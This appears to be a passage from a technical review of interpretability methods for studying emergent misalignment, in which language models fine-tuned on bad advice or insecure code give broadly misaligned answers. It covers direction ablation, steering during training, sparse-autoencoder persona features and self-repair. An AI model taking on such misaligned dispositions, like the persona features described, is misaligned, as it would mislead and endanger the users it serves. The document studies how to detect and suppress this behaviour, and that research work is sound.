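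Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each organism's top five heads with those of the same heads in the unmodified model. Misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical organism, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. The answers did not become less coherent. If the unmodified model's rate was zero, the replacement removed 41%, 75% and 73% of the misalignment. The medical organism in particular must rely on other components as well. Haseeb and Tahir ranked only attention heads, although their fine-tuning had also changed the feed-forward parts of each layer.

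The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between organisms. When Haseeb and Tahir put one organism's head outputs into another, the average effect on the second organism's preference for misaligned answers was 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of its own heads. This is good evidence of a common mechanism among organisms trained on advice, at least in one small model. But the generation results rest on only nine questions. The experiment also replaced everything those heads contributed, so it doesn't show how much of their effect passed through the single direction used to find them.

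### Setting the coordinate to a value other than zero

Directional ablation is one version of a more general operation. An experimenter can replace an activation's coordinate along v with any value k:

h′ = h + (k − h·v)v

Zero ablation sets k, the activation's coordinate along the direction, to 0. Mean ablation sets k to its average over a reference set, such as aligned responses. Resample ablation sets k to its value in the model's activation on another input.

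In the earlier two-dimensional example, v was (0.6, 0.8), and the activation h = (7, 1) had a coordinate of 5 along v. Zero ablation changed h to (4, −3). The aligned responses had an average coordinate of 2.8 along v, so mean ablation would change h to (5.68, −0.76). Mean ablation would therefore move h by 2.2 instead of 5, to a coordinate that is normal for an aligned response.

Removing the large common component could help explain why misalignment rose in the Olmo experiment. In the numerical example, the activation had a coordinate of 50 along the insecure-code direction, and setting it to zero raised the coordinate along the medical direction by 2. If the average for aligned responses were 48, mean ablation would set the insecure-code coordinate to 48 instead, raising the medical coordinate by only 0.08. If misalignment still rose under mean ablation, the common component could not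 be the explanation.

Mean ablation sets every token's coordinate along the direction to the same average, so what it tests depends on which responses are averaged. Averaging over both aligned and misaligned responses removes the variation between them but leaves every answer partway towards misalignment. Averaging over aligned responses is better for restoring good behaviour, but it still holds the coordinate constant within an answer, even if it normally rises and falls for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

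Resampling keeps realistic variation, but a coordinate taken from an unrelated answer may not fit the rest of the activation. Haseeb and Tahir avoid this problem in their head replacements by running the organism and the unmodified model on the same text and, at each step, replacing a head's output in the organism with the same head's output in the unmodified model. This undoes what fine-tuning changed in those heads and keeps their ordinary function. One could do the same for a direction by setting k to the unmodified model's coordinate on the same text. This would test whether the change along that direction is necessary for misalignment, which is closer to the claim about mediation than testing whether the whole coordinate is necessary.

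### Projection and steering during training

Experimenters can also intervene during training, when the details of the operation matter even more. Drake and Eberstadt both removed a misalignment direction and steered away from it, with opposite results. All three experiments below used Qwen2.5 models.

| Intervention | Model organism | Rate without it | Rate with it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
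| Project out during training | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Project out of the finished model | 32B, all weights trained, bad medical advice | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| Steer away during training | 7B, all weights trained, bad medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |

Nadaf mistakenly describes the fall from 21.4% to 9.8% as another case of projection during training. According to Drake and Eberstadt's own paper, it came from ablating the direction in a model that was already misaligned. It is therefore evidence that the direction helps to express misalignment, but not evidence about whether projection would have stopped the misalignment from forming. Ablating a band of layers lowered the rate to 9.8% with little change in coherence. Ablating every layer lowered it to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent, so some of that further drop may not be an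 improvement in behaviour.

Steering away from the direction during training made the finished model about twice as misaligned. Nadaf quotes a rise from 24% to 51% with one training run per condition. Drake and Eberstadt have since repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and misalignment rose by 23 to 27 percentage points each time. In the first run, weaker steering raised it to 37.8%.

Their explanation is that the model learned to compensate. Suppose the experimenter subtracts 4 from the coordinate along v at every training step, and a higher coordinate helps the model reproduce the bad advice. Training will then reward weight changes that add the 4 back. When the experimenter switches off the steering to test the model, the learned addition remains and pushes the coordinate above its usual value. Projection doesn't reward such changes at the layer where it is applied, because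 it deletes whatever the model writes along v before a larger contribution can reach later layers and improve the training loss.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, Runjin Chen and colleagues reduced unwanted traits in 2025 by steering towards them during training. Compensation also helps explain this apparently opposite method. The added vector supplied the trait, so training put less pressure on the model to learn it.

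The two training experiments differ in model size, training data and fine-tuning method, so the comparison between projection and steering is less clean than it appears in the table. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the data matter because a LoRA trained on insecure code uses the misalignment direction as a shortcut, so removing it works, while full training on bad medical advice builds a more distributed solution. Nadaf's result complicates this explanation, because projection completely prevented misalignment in a model trained on openly bad advice, although Nadaf used LoRA. The missing experiment would apply projection and steering to the same model with the same data.

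### What random controls rule out

A random control tests whether an intervention would have had the same effect along any direction. For steering, the random vector should have the same length as the real one, because adding a longer vector disturbs the model more. For projection, the random subspace should at least have the same number of dimensions as the real one.

Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions is a weak control. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, r/d of an activation's squared length, which is 0.08% for four dimensions out of 5,120. Projecting out such a subspace hardly changes the model, so it is not surprising that misalignment stayed at 27.5% when Nadaf did this. A subspace extracted from the model's activations probably contains much more of their squared length, so removing it may cause more damage regardless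 of what it represents.

Nadaf did not run a usage-matched control, which would remove the same share of the activation along directions unrelated to misalignment. The existing control shows that the projection software did not lower misalignment by itself, but it doesn't rule out that removing any heavily used subspace would have lowered it too. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace, so the confidence interval covers variation between questions but not between subspaces.

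Drake and Eberstadt used a stronger control for the ablation of their finished medical organism. They matched a random ablation to the real one on coherence. Misalignment stayed near 22% with the random ablation but fell to 9.8% with the real one, which makes it less likely that general damage to the model caused the fall. In a separate experiment, they added directions to a model instead of removing them, and included one that represents sentiment. The rate of misaligned answers was 3.55% with the misalignment direction, 0.38% with the sentiment direction, and 0.55% with nothing added, so the effect did not come from adding just any meaningful direction.

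Haseeb and Tahir compared their chosen heads with ten random sets, each with the same number of heads in every layer. In each of the three organisms, replacing the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the random sets. If the chosen heads were no different from the random ones, this would happen about one time in eleven for a given organism. However, they did not match the random heads to the chosen ones on how much fine-tuning had changed them, and replacing a head that fine-tuning barely changed has almost no effect. They also made the medical replacement in a model trained on good medical advice. Its preference for misaligned answers barely changed, which suggests that these five heads have no general influence on that preference.

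### Overlap with the assistant direction

In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues described another direction in language models, which separates the usual assistant character from other characters. Nadaf found that the misalignment subspace overlapped with this direction, with an average cosine of 0.565 over the three layers. Projection might therefore have prevented misalignment by disturbing the assistant character in general.

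To test this, Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the fine-tuning. For a single vector v and an assistant direction s, this means replacing v with

v − (v·s)s

and scaling the result to length one. At a cosine of 0.565, the subtraction removes about 32% of the vector's squared length. The misalignment rate was again 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the organism without projection.

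The assistant direction is therefore not responsible for the result. This check tests a specific alternative explanation, which a random subspace can't do, but it tests only that one. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style and topic, and their overlaps with the shared misalignment core were 0.182 and 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are low, but far above the 0.0016 expected by chance. Nadaf did not repeat the fine-tuning with these overlaps removed.

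### Misalignment or the capacity to portray a bad character

The most serious side effect of projection in Nadaf's experiment was that it eliminated the behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, which was giving bad advice in the training domain. Narrow adherence, a measure of how consistently the finished model gave this advice, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had required in advance that it change by no more than five percentage points.

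Projection may have removed a structure specific to misalignment, including bad advice in one domain, or it may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. Either would stop the model from giving misaligned answers, but they support different conclusions about mediation. A model that can't portray a bad character will give aligned answers regardless of what would otherwise have caused misaligned ones, so its good behaviour under test doesn't show that misalignment originally acted through the removed subspace.

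Narrow adherence can't settle the question because Nadaf calculated it from the same alignment scores as the misalignment rate. Any intervention that raises all the scores must also lower adherence to bad advice. A model trained on good advice kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same projection, but this isn't independent evidence either, because high alignment scores count as success for that model. The projected model's average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, which rules out a collapse into nonsense, but Nadaf didn't test its general capabilities.

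A related experiment suggests that the loss of capacity is a real possibility. Nadaf prevented a fine-tune from changing the weights along eight directions shared by earlier misaligned organisms. The model's preference for misaligned answers, measured by comparing their log-probabilities with those of aligned answers, fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 when the restriction applied to random directions. A similar measure of the model's ability to depict a capable bad author on demand fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while it was 9.56 under the random restriction. Nadaf restricted weights and not activations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the projection experiment. But it shows that an intervention can reduce misalignment and also damage the model's ability to portray bad characters.

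Nadaf also edited the finished model's weights to try to remove the disposition to misbehave while sparing the ability to depict a bad author. The ability fell more than the disposition, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Nadaf describes this as the least powerful of the three weight-editing tests. The edit may also have failed because of how Nadaf translated the directions into weights, since the other two edits used the same translation and failed too.

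Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment is more encouraging. When they projected out the misalignment direction during training, the model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. It therefore kept most of the narrow behaviour while broad misalignment fell. They measured code security separately from the alignment of conversational answers, which avoids the circularity in Nadaf's adherence score. But they report a rate of 27.8% for the model trained without any projection. If that figure is comparable, even the random projection greatly weakened the narrow behaviour. A model can also write insecure code without portraying a bad character, so keeping this skill doesn't show that it can still portray one.

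The direct test would be to ask the projected model to write a convincing villain or imitate a reckless adviser, with a clear instruction that this is fiction. Nadaf built a question set for this purpose and used it in the weight-restriction experiment, but did not run it on the model whose misalignment had fallen to zero.

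## Removing sparse-autoencoder features and what reconstruction error leaves behind

Since a difference-of-means direction may capture more than misalignment, some researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to choose what to remove. An SAE is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned features, each with its own direction. Researchers train it on ordinary text, without labels for misaligned behaviour, then work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active. But an SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, and the part it misses may also contain misalignment.

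### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

For an activation x, the decomposition is

x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + e

Here b is a constant vector learned in training, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature fires on the current token. The reconstruction is b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, and the reconstruction error e is x minus the reconstruction. The equation therefore holds exactly by definition for every activation, however poor the SAE is.

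The SAE calculates the fᵢ by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding a constant to each result and setting most of the results to zero. One common design keeps only the k largest values, and another zeroes every value below a learned threshold. Training reduces the squared length of e while keeping the number of active features small. These aims conflict because a few dozen features can rarely add up to exactly the original activation, which has thousands of dimensions.

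Ablating a feature removes fᵢdᵢ from the activation x, while directional ablation along dᵢ removes (x·dᵢ)dᵢ. These differ because the coordinate x·dᵢ can include contributions from other features and from the error, as well as the feature's own strength fᵢ. Other features contribute because an SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular.

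### Two ways to ablate a feature

An experimenter can delete fᵢdᵢ from the reconstruction and pass the edited reconstruction to the later layers in place of x. This discards the reconstruction error e, and losing e changes the model's behaviour even if no feature has been edited. The experimenter can instead subtract fᵢdᵢ from x, which keeps e and any misalignment signal in it.

In an invented example, misalignment acts along a unit vector u, and an activation has a coordinate of 10 along it. A misaligned-persona feature fires at 8, and its direction has a cosine of 0.8 with u, so it supplies 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 of the coordinate. Ablating the feature leaves 3.6, of which other features supply 2.1, the reconstruction error e supplies 1.5 and the decoder bias b supplies nothing.

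| Vector passed to later layers | Coordinate along u |
|---|---|
| Original activation | 10.0 |
| Unedited reconstruction | 8.5 |
| Activation with the feature subtracted | 3.6 |
| Reconstruction with the feature deleted | 2.1 |

The feature's actual contribution is a fall of 6.4, found by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. The fall of 7.9 between the first and last rows also includes 1.5 from discarding e, so running the model with the unedited reconstruction is a necessary control.

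Experiments that measure misalignment rates need the same control, a run with the unedited reconstruction. Suppose a model organism gives misaligned answers 20% of the time normally, 14% with the unedited reconstruction, and 5% when the feature is also deleted. Then 6 points of the 15-point drop come from the reconstruction, not from deleting the feature. The experimenter should also report coherence for the unedited reconstruction, because a poor SAE can garble the answers even when no feature is deleted.

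Subtracting the feature from x avoids this problem, since x stays the same if the experimenter edits nothing. But if misalignment remains, the experimenter can't tell from the rate whether it comes from other features or from e. To find out, the experimenter could also project u out of e alone, replacing e with e − (e·u)u. In the example, this would lower the coordinate from 3.6 to 2.1 and keep the rest of the error.

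### The persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known search for misalignment features. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on middle-layer activations from GPT-4o's base model, the version before it was trained as an assistant. The activations came from 136 billion tokens of pretraining data, with 64 features active on each token. The researchers then applied the SAE to the assistant before and after fine-tuning on bad data.

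Wang and colleagues measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned answers. They averaged these rises over nine misaligned models, took the 1,000 features with the largest averages as candidates, and numbered each feature by its rank. They then steered the original GPT-4o along each candidate by adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, and kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment. For these, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They selected ten of the 40 features for the final set.

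The most effective feature was number 10, the toxic-persona feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others represent sarcasm, and number 573 represents first-person narrative. How much a feature's activation rose was therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction along each of the ten features, again capping incoherence at 10%, and this reduced misalignment. They chart the average fall for each feature in percentage points but do not state the values or how much misalignment remained, so the fraction removed, F, is unknown for all ten. Because they used the same 44 prompts to rank the features, select them and measure their effects, the effects on new questions may be somewhat smaller.

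These experiments steered models along features rather than ablating them, and several features produced misalignment. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering towards satire could cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice tended to activate features for satire and sarcastic fiction, while those trained on subtly bad advice tended to activate one for understatement. Steering along any single feature did not reproduce the pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model.

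The ten features may not correspond to ten separate mechanisms. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work in which larger SAEs split a feature of a smaller SAE into several more specific ones. Some of GPT-4o's sarcasm features may be the result of such splitting, since their directions were the most similar among the ten. Splitting is a less convincing explanation for the toxic-persona and satire features, which produced different behaviour.

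A low misalignment rate also doesn't show that a feature's activation has returned to normal. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an insecure-code model on correct health advice, misalignment fell to 0.5% within 35 training steps, but the toxic-persona feature did not return to its original level. In another experiment, the feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Both results would make sense if misbehaviour appears only above some threshold, as it did when Nadaf injected directions into an unmodified model.

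### Why steering away from a feature is weaker evidence than ablating it

Negative steering can cancel misalignment that did not come from the feature. In the invented example, subtracting 12.5 times the feature's direction lowers the coordinate along u by 12.5 × 0.8 = 10, leaving zero, although only 6.4 of that 10 came from the feature. The same subtraction would lower the coordinate by 10 even on a token where the feature was inactive. Ablation removes only the feature's contribution, so if ablating the feature stopped the misbehaviour, that would be better evidence than steering that the misbehaviour normally depends on the feature.

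Steering an SAE feature is also mathematically the same as steering along any other vector. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, proved this for a method that defends against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their method changes selected feature strengths by fixed amounts Δᵢ, reconstructs the activation and adds the error back:

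b + Σ(fᵢ + Δᵢ)dᵢ + e = x + ΣΔᵢdᵢ

The reconstruction from the original feature strengths plus the error equals x, so the procedure adds one fixed vector, ΣΔᵢdᵢ, to x. In tests on four models, changing the strengths and adding the vector directly gave results that differed on average by less than two parts in ten million.

The number of features an experimenter steers is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions a behaviour has. Assogba and colleagues often needed tens to hundreds of features for an effective defence, but any fixed setting of those features shifts activations along only one direction. The choice of features did matter, since at the same layer their vector gave a better balance of safety and general ability than a difference-of-means vector in all four models. Ablating many features, unlike steering them, isn't equivalent to adding one fixed vector, because the strengths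 fᵢ vary from token to token.

### Steering persona features in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search with public SAEs for four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and reported the numbers that are missing for GPT-4o. They fine-tuned one version of each model on bad medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two versions cancels changes that come from the field itself, which are a problem for some difference-of-means directions. They then chose 126 candidate features, mainly by reading descriptions of those whose activation differed most.

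Adding the feature's direction to a well-behaved model produced coherent misalignment for 25 of the 126 features. The strongest, a jailbreak-persona feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The next table gives the lowest misalignment rates the researchers found, at an acceptable level of incoherence, when they steered misaligned models away from some of these features.

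| Model | Feature steered against | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | AI colonisation | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Infidelity advice | 29.2% | 30.8% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
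| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 11.7% | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 25.4% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 4.2% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 4.2% | 17.9% | 14.6% |

With the version trained on good advice as the baseline, the best feature for each model and field removed between 57% of the added misalignment (Qwen, security) and all of it (Gemma 2, legal). Some misalignment remained in most cases, even though steering can overshoot. The best feature also varied with the training data. For Gemma 3, the AI-colonisation feature worked better than the jailbreak persona on the legal organism and slightly worse on the security one.

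How strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well steering against it suppressed misalignment. In Gemma 2, the features for megalomaniacal declarations and gender morality each made the well-behaved model misaligned about 35% of the time. Steering against the first nearly eliminated misalignment in all three organisms, while steering against the second left misalignment rates of 9.6% to 14.6%. In Gemma 3, the AI-colonisation feature caused only 4.4% misalignment, but steering against it suppressed misalignment well. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a feature matches the mechanism behind a particular organism's misalignment. If that is right, showing that a direction can produce misalignment doesn't establish that a fine-tuned organism uses it.

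Each rate comes from 240 answers, 30 to each of eight questions, so a rate of 0.4% is one misaligned answer. Choosing the best of several steering strengths on these same questions also makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. For some organisms, the researchers had to accept more than 10% incoherence because the unsteered model already exceeded that level. Llama's rate of 8.3% on the security data, for instance, came with 22.9% of answers incoherent.

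The full results may also contain a transcription error. A parody feature in Llama and a clandestine-operations feature in Gemma 2 have identical misalignment and incoherence rates in all three fields. At least one set of rates is probably wrong, though neither feature appears in the table above.

Vetter and colleagues report a random control for inducing misalignment but no equivalent for suppressing it. In three of the models, they steered well-behaved versions along 50 random features from the same group of strongly shifted features as the ones they had selected. The average misalignment rate was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. This is a demanding test because fine-tuning had changed the activation of the random features too. Without a similar test for suppression, it's unclear how much negative steering along an arbitrary feature would reduce misalignment.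 Positive steering along features that fine-tuning had weakened also suppressed misalignment, which is another reason not to treat successful suppression as proof of a unique cause.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether making a feature more active through training is enough to cause misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 features, and fine-tuned the models on them. This made the targeted feature more active in 21 cases. For three features, they also cleaned up human-written documents and paired them with suitable questions, but fine-tuning on these produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers and often greatly reduced coherence. Fine-tuning on synthetic answers based on the same material produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers and left coherence largely intact. The loss of coherence makes the human-written results hard to interpret,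 but training can evidently make a persona feature more active without producing broad misalignment.

### What the reconstruction error contains

In one of the first detailed studies of reconstruction error, Engels and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted a matrix to predict the error e from the original activation x. The predicted part is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. The prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in e, depending on the SAE, and typically about half.

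The high share of linear error suggests that an SAE mostly fails to learn some groups of directions. If a misalignment direction were in one of these groups, a difference of means could find it, but it would be missing from the SAE's features. A search for misaligned-persona features would then find only the related directions that the SAE had learned.

A larger SAE captures more of the linear error, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed about the same as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active features did not change. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. They concluded that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer features that a bigger SAE could learn.

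Both parts of the error affect the model's output. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with their reconstructions, the model became worse at predicting the next token. Adding back either part recovered some of the lost accuracy, roughly in proportion to that part's size. These measurements used ordinary text and did not test for misalignment, but they show that discarding e is itself a substantial intervention, which is why the unedited-reconstruction control is needed.

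In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damaged prediction more than adding a random vector of the same length as the error e. Engels and colleagues describe two follow-up studies in which this gap disappeared when the random vector pointed along the difference between two real activations. A purely random vector is therefore a weak control for an SAE's error, as a random subspace is for projection, and comparisons should use a random disturbance built from real activations.

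### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

Papers often describe an SAE's quality by the share of variation that its reconstruction fails to explain. This share can be low even if the SAE misses the misalignment signal. Suppose that, after subtracting the mean activation, an activation has length 100 and a coordinate of 10 along the misalignment direction. Variation is measured in squared length, so the signal accounts for 10²/100², or 1%, of it. An SAE that explains 90% of the variation could still leave the entire signal in its error.

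Reconstruction quality is also a poor guide to how features act together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs for the same site in Gemma 3 1B on simple language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The share of variation an SAE left unexplained was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to −0.01) with errors in predicting the sign of the features' joint effect. Those errors correlated more strongly (0.27 to 0.43) with a measure of how well the features' separate effects accounted for their combined effect.

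Testing features one at a time may not predict the result of ablating them together. If ablating either of two persona features alone removes 30% of the misalignment, ablating both could remove 60%, or not much more than 30% if they have the same effect on later layers. Experimenters have to ablate the whole set to measure the combined effect.

### Applying an autoencoder to a model it was not trained on

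In studies of misalignment, the SAE has usually not been trained on the misaligned model. Fine-tuning may create a direction that was absent from the SAE's training activations. The SAE would then have no feature for that direction, and the change would appear either in the reconstruction error e or in existing features that only partly resemble the new direction.

Wang and colleagues took this risk deliberately. They trained their SAE on pretraining data because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They also argue that a brief fine-tune leaves most representations similar enough for a standard SAE to work, and that longer fine-tuning may require other tools. Their success in finding features that control misalignment supports this choice. But searching only features from pretraining can't reveal one that fine-tuning created, so it can't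 show that misalignment acts only through old features. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method.

Nadaf prevented misalignment using directions from the unmodified model, which is independent evidence that representations that predate fine-tuning matter. But the same subspace was much less effective on a model organism that had already been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning may also have added something.

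SAEs have some practical value outside the model they were trained on. For Gemma 2 2B, Assogba and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned model with an SAE trained on the base model, and it outperformed difference-of-means steering. They left out the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat, because these are unlike the text the SAEs were trained on. The result is encouraging for steering, which only requires the SAE to supply a useful vector, but it is much weaker support for ablation, because the features must also account for what the model is doing.

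An experimenter can measure how much of the fine-tuning change an SAE misses. Run the unmodified model and the organism on the same text, and let x and x′ be their activations at the same token. Applying the SAE to both and subtracting gives

x′ − x = Σ(f′ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ + (e′ − e)

The constant b cancels. The sum is the part of the change that the features describe, and e′ − e is the part they miss. Taking the dot product of each term with the misalignment direction shows how much each part contributes to the change along that direction. If fine-tuning raised the coordinate along that direction by 5 and the error accounted for 2 of that, ablating any number of features while keeping the error term could not remove those 2.

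A large share in the reconstruction error would be a reason to train a new SAE on the organism's activations, or to use a crosscoder, a related network that can learn one set of features from two models. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both suggest crosscoders as a next step.

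## Compensation by the rest of the network after ablation

Even when an experimenter removes the right direction, the ablation may understate how much the direction mattered. Removing it changes the input to every later layer, and the resulting changes in those layers' outputs can make up for part of what was removed. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect. Self-repair could explain some of the misalignment that remains after ablation, but the evidence for it comes from much simpler behaviour, such as completing a factual statement.

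### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the most likely next token, which is its score before conversion to a probability.

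They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit while every other layer's output stays fixed. It is easy to compute because the residual stream is a sum, and each part of the sum adds to the logit separately. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let all later layers respond.

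For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation also deprives later layers of information they might use. Suppose a layer contributes 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer. Ablating it would lower the logit by 2.0 if no other layer responded. If later layers add back 1.4, the logit falls by only 0.6, and the layer looks less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests. If a rival answer's logit stays the same, the odds of the correct answer over that rival then fall by a factor of only 1.8, instead of 7.4 without compensation.

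McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for an ablated attention layer in two ways. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers (the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately) normally lower the logit of the leading answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These layers lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated.

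In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, as in the example. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations, and MLP layers for more after late ones. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the MLP layers. The paper's 92% figure for that layer measures how closely compensation tracked the direct effect from prompt to prompt, not how much it restored.

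Earlier researchers suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so it learns to work without them. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### Why later layers compensate

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token. Later components sometimes restored very little and sometimes restored more than the ablation had removed, so that the model predicted the next token better without the head.

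Part of the repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, a step known as normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the factor is S before the ablation and S′ afterwards, and later heads and neurons don't respond, the logit changes by

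(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of around 30% for the contribution of normalisation, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair.

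Normalisation also affects directional ablation, because projecting out a direction always shortens the activation unless its coordinate is already zero. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² − (h·v)²

If the coordinate along v accounts for 4% of the activation's squared length, ablating it makes the activation 2% shorter, and the next normalisation makes every other coordinate about 2% larger. If it accounts for 36%, the other coordinates grow by 25%. Any misalignment signal along those coordinates grows by the same factor.

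Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the erasure to individual neurons. Each MLP layer in Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, yet a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect. In a smaller model, the most important neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so it would be hard to prevent compensation by switching off a fixed set.

They advise experimenters to avoid zero ablation where possible, or to hold the normalisation factor fixed. An ablation can create activations that no input would produce, and some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of that.

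### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that much apparent repair comes from components that already counteract the ablated one in the intact model. Once that component is removed, they no longer have its effect to counteract, so the output falls by less than expected.

They tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. One or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of each model's total effect on the verdict. They set the core's activation to a range of values and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

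They express each value as a dose. If the activation is p on one statement and q on its partner, setting it to k gives a dose of

λ = (p + q − 2k) / (q − p)

The dose is +1 if the activation keeps its original value, 0 if it is midway between the values for the two statements, and −1 if it takes the partner's value. Zero ablation sets k to 0, which can correspond to almost any dose, depending on p and q.

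In the earlier two-dimensional example, misaligned responses had an average coordinate of 7.8 along the misalignment direction v, and aligned responses averaged 2.8. For the misaligned average, setting the coordinate to zero gives a dose of 10.6/−5, or −2.12. The ablation pushes the activation well past the aligned average, to a point that may lie outside the model's normal range. If the two averages had been 2.5 and −2.5, zero would have been exactly halfway between them.

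Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of a later component to the correct verdict often followed a straight line:

E(λ) = b + gλ

Here b is a constant and g measures how the component responds to the core. If g is negative, the component is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. If g is positive, it is a relay, which passes the signal on. In Gemma 2 9B, one counterweight's contribution rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

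Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at other doses between −1 and +1 fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. If a component switched on only after an ablation, its response would more likely stay flat at first and then rise.

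The apparent repair therefore depends on the dose. Suppose a counterweight has b = 0.5 and g = −1.5, so that it contributes −1.0 in the intact model. At a dose of 0 it would contribute 0.5, an apparent repair of 1.5. At −2.12 it would contribute 3.68, an apparent repair of 4.68, if the response stayed linear that far. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off beyond −1, so the actual value would probably be lower, but zero ablation could still greatly exaggerate the repair.

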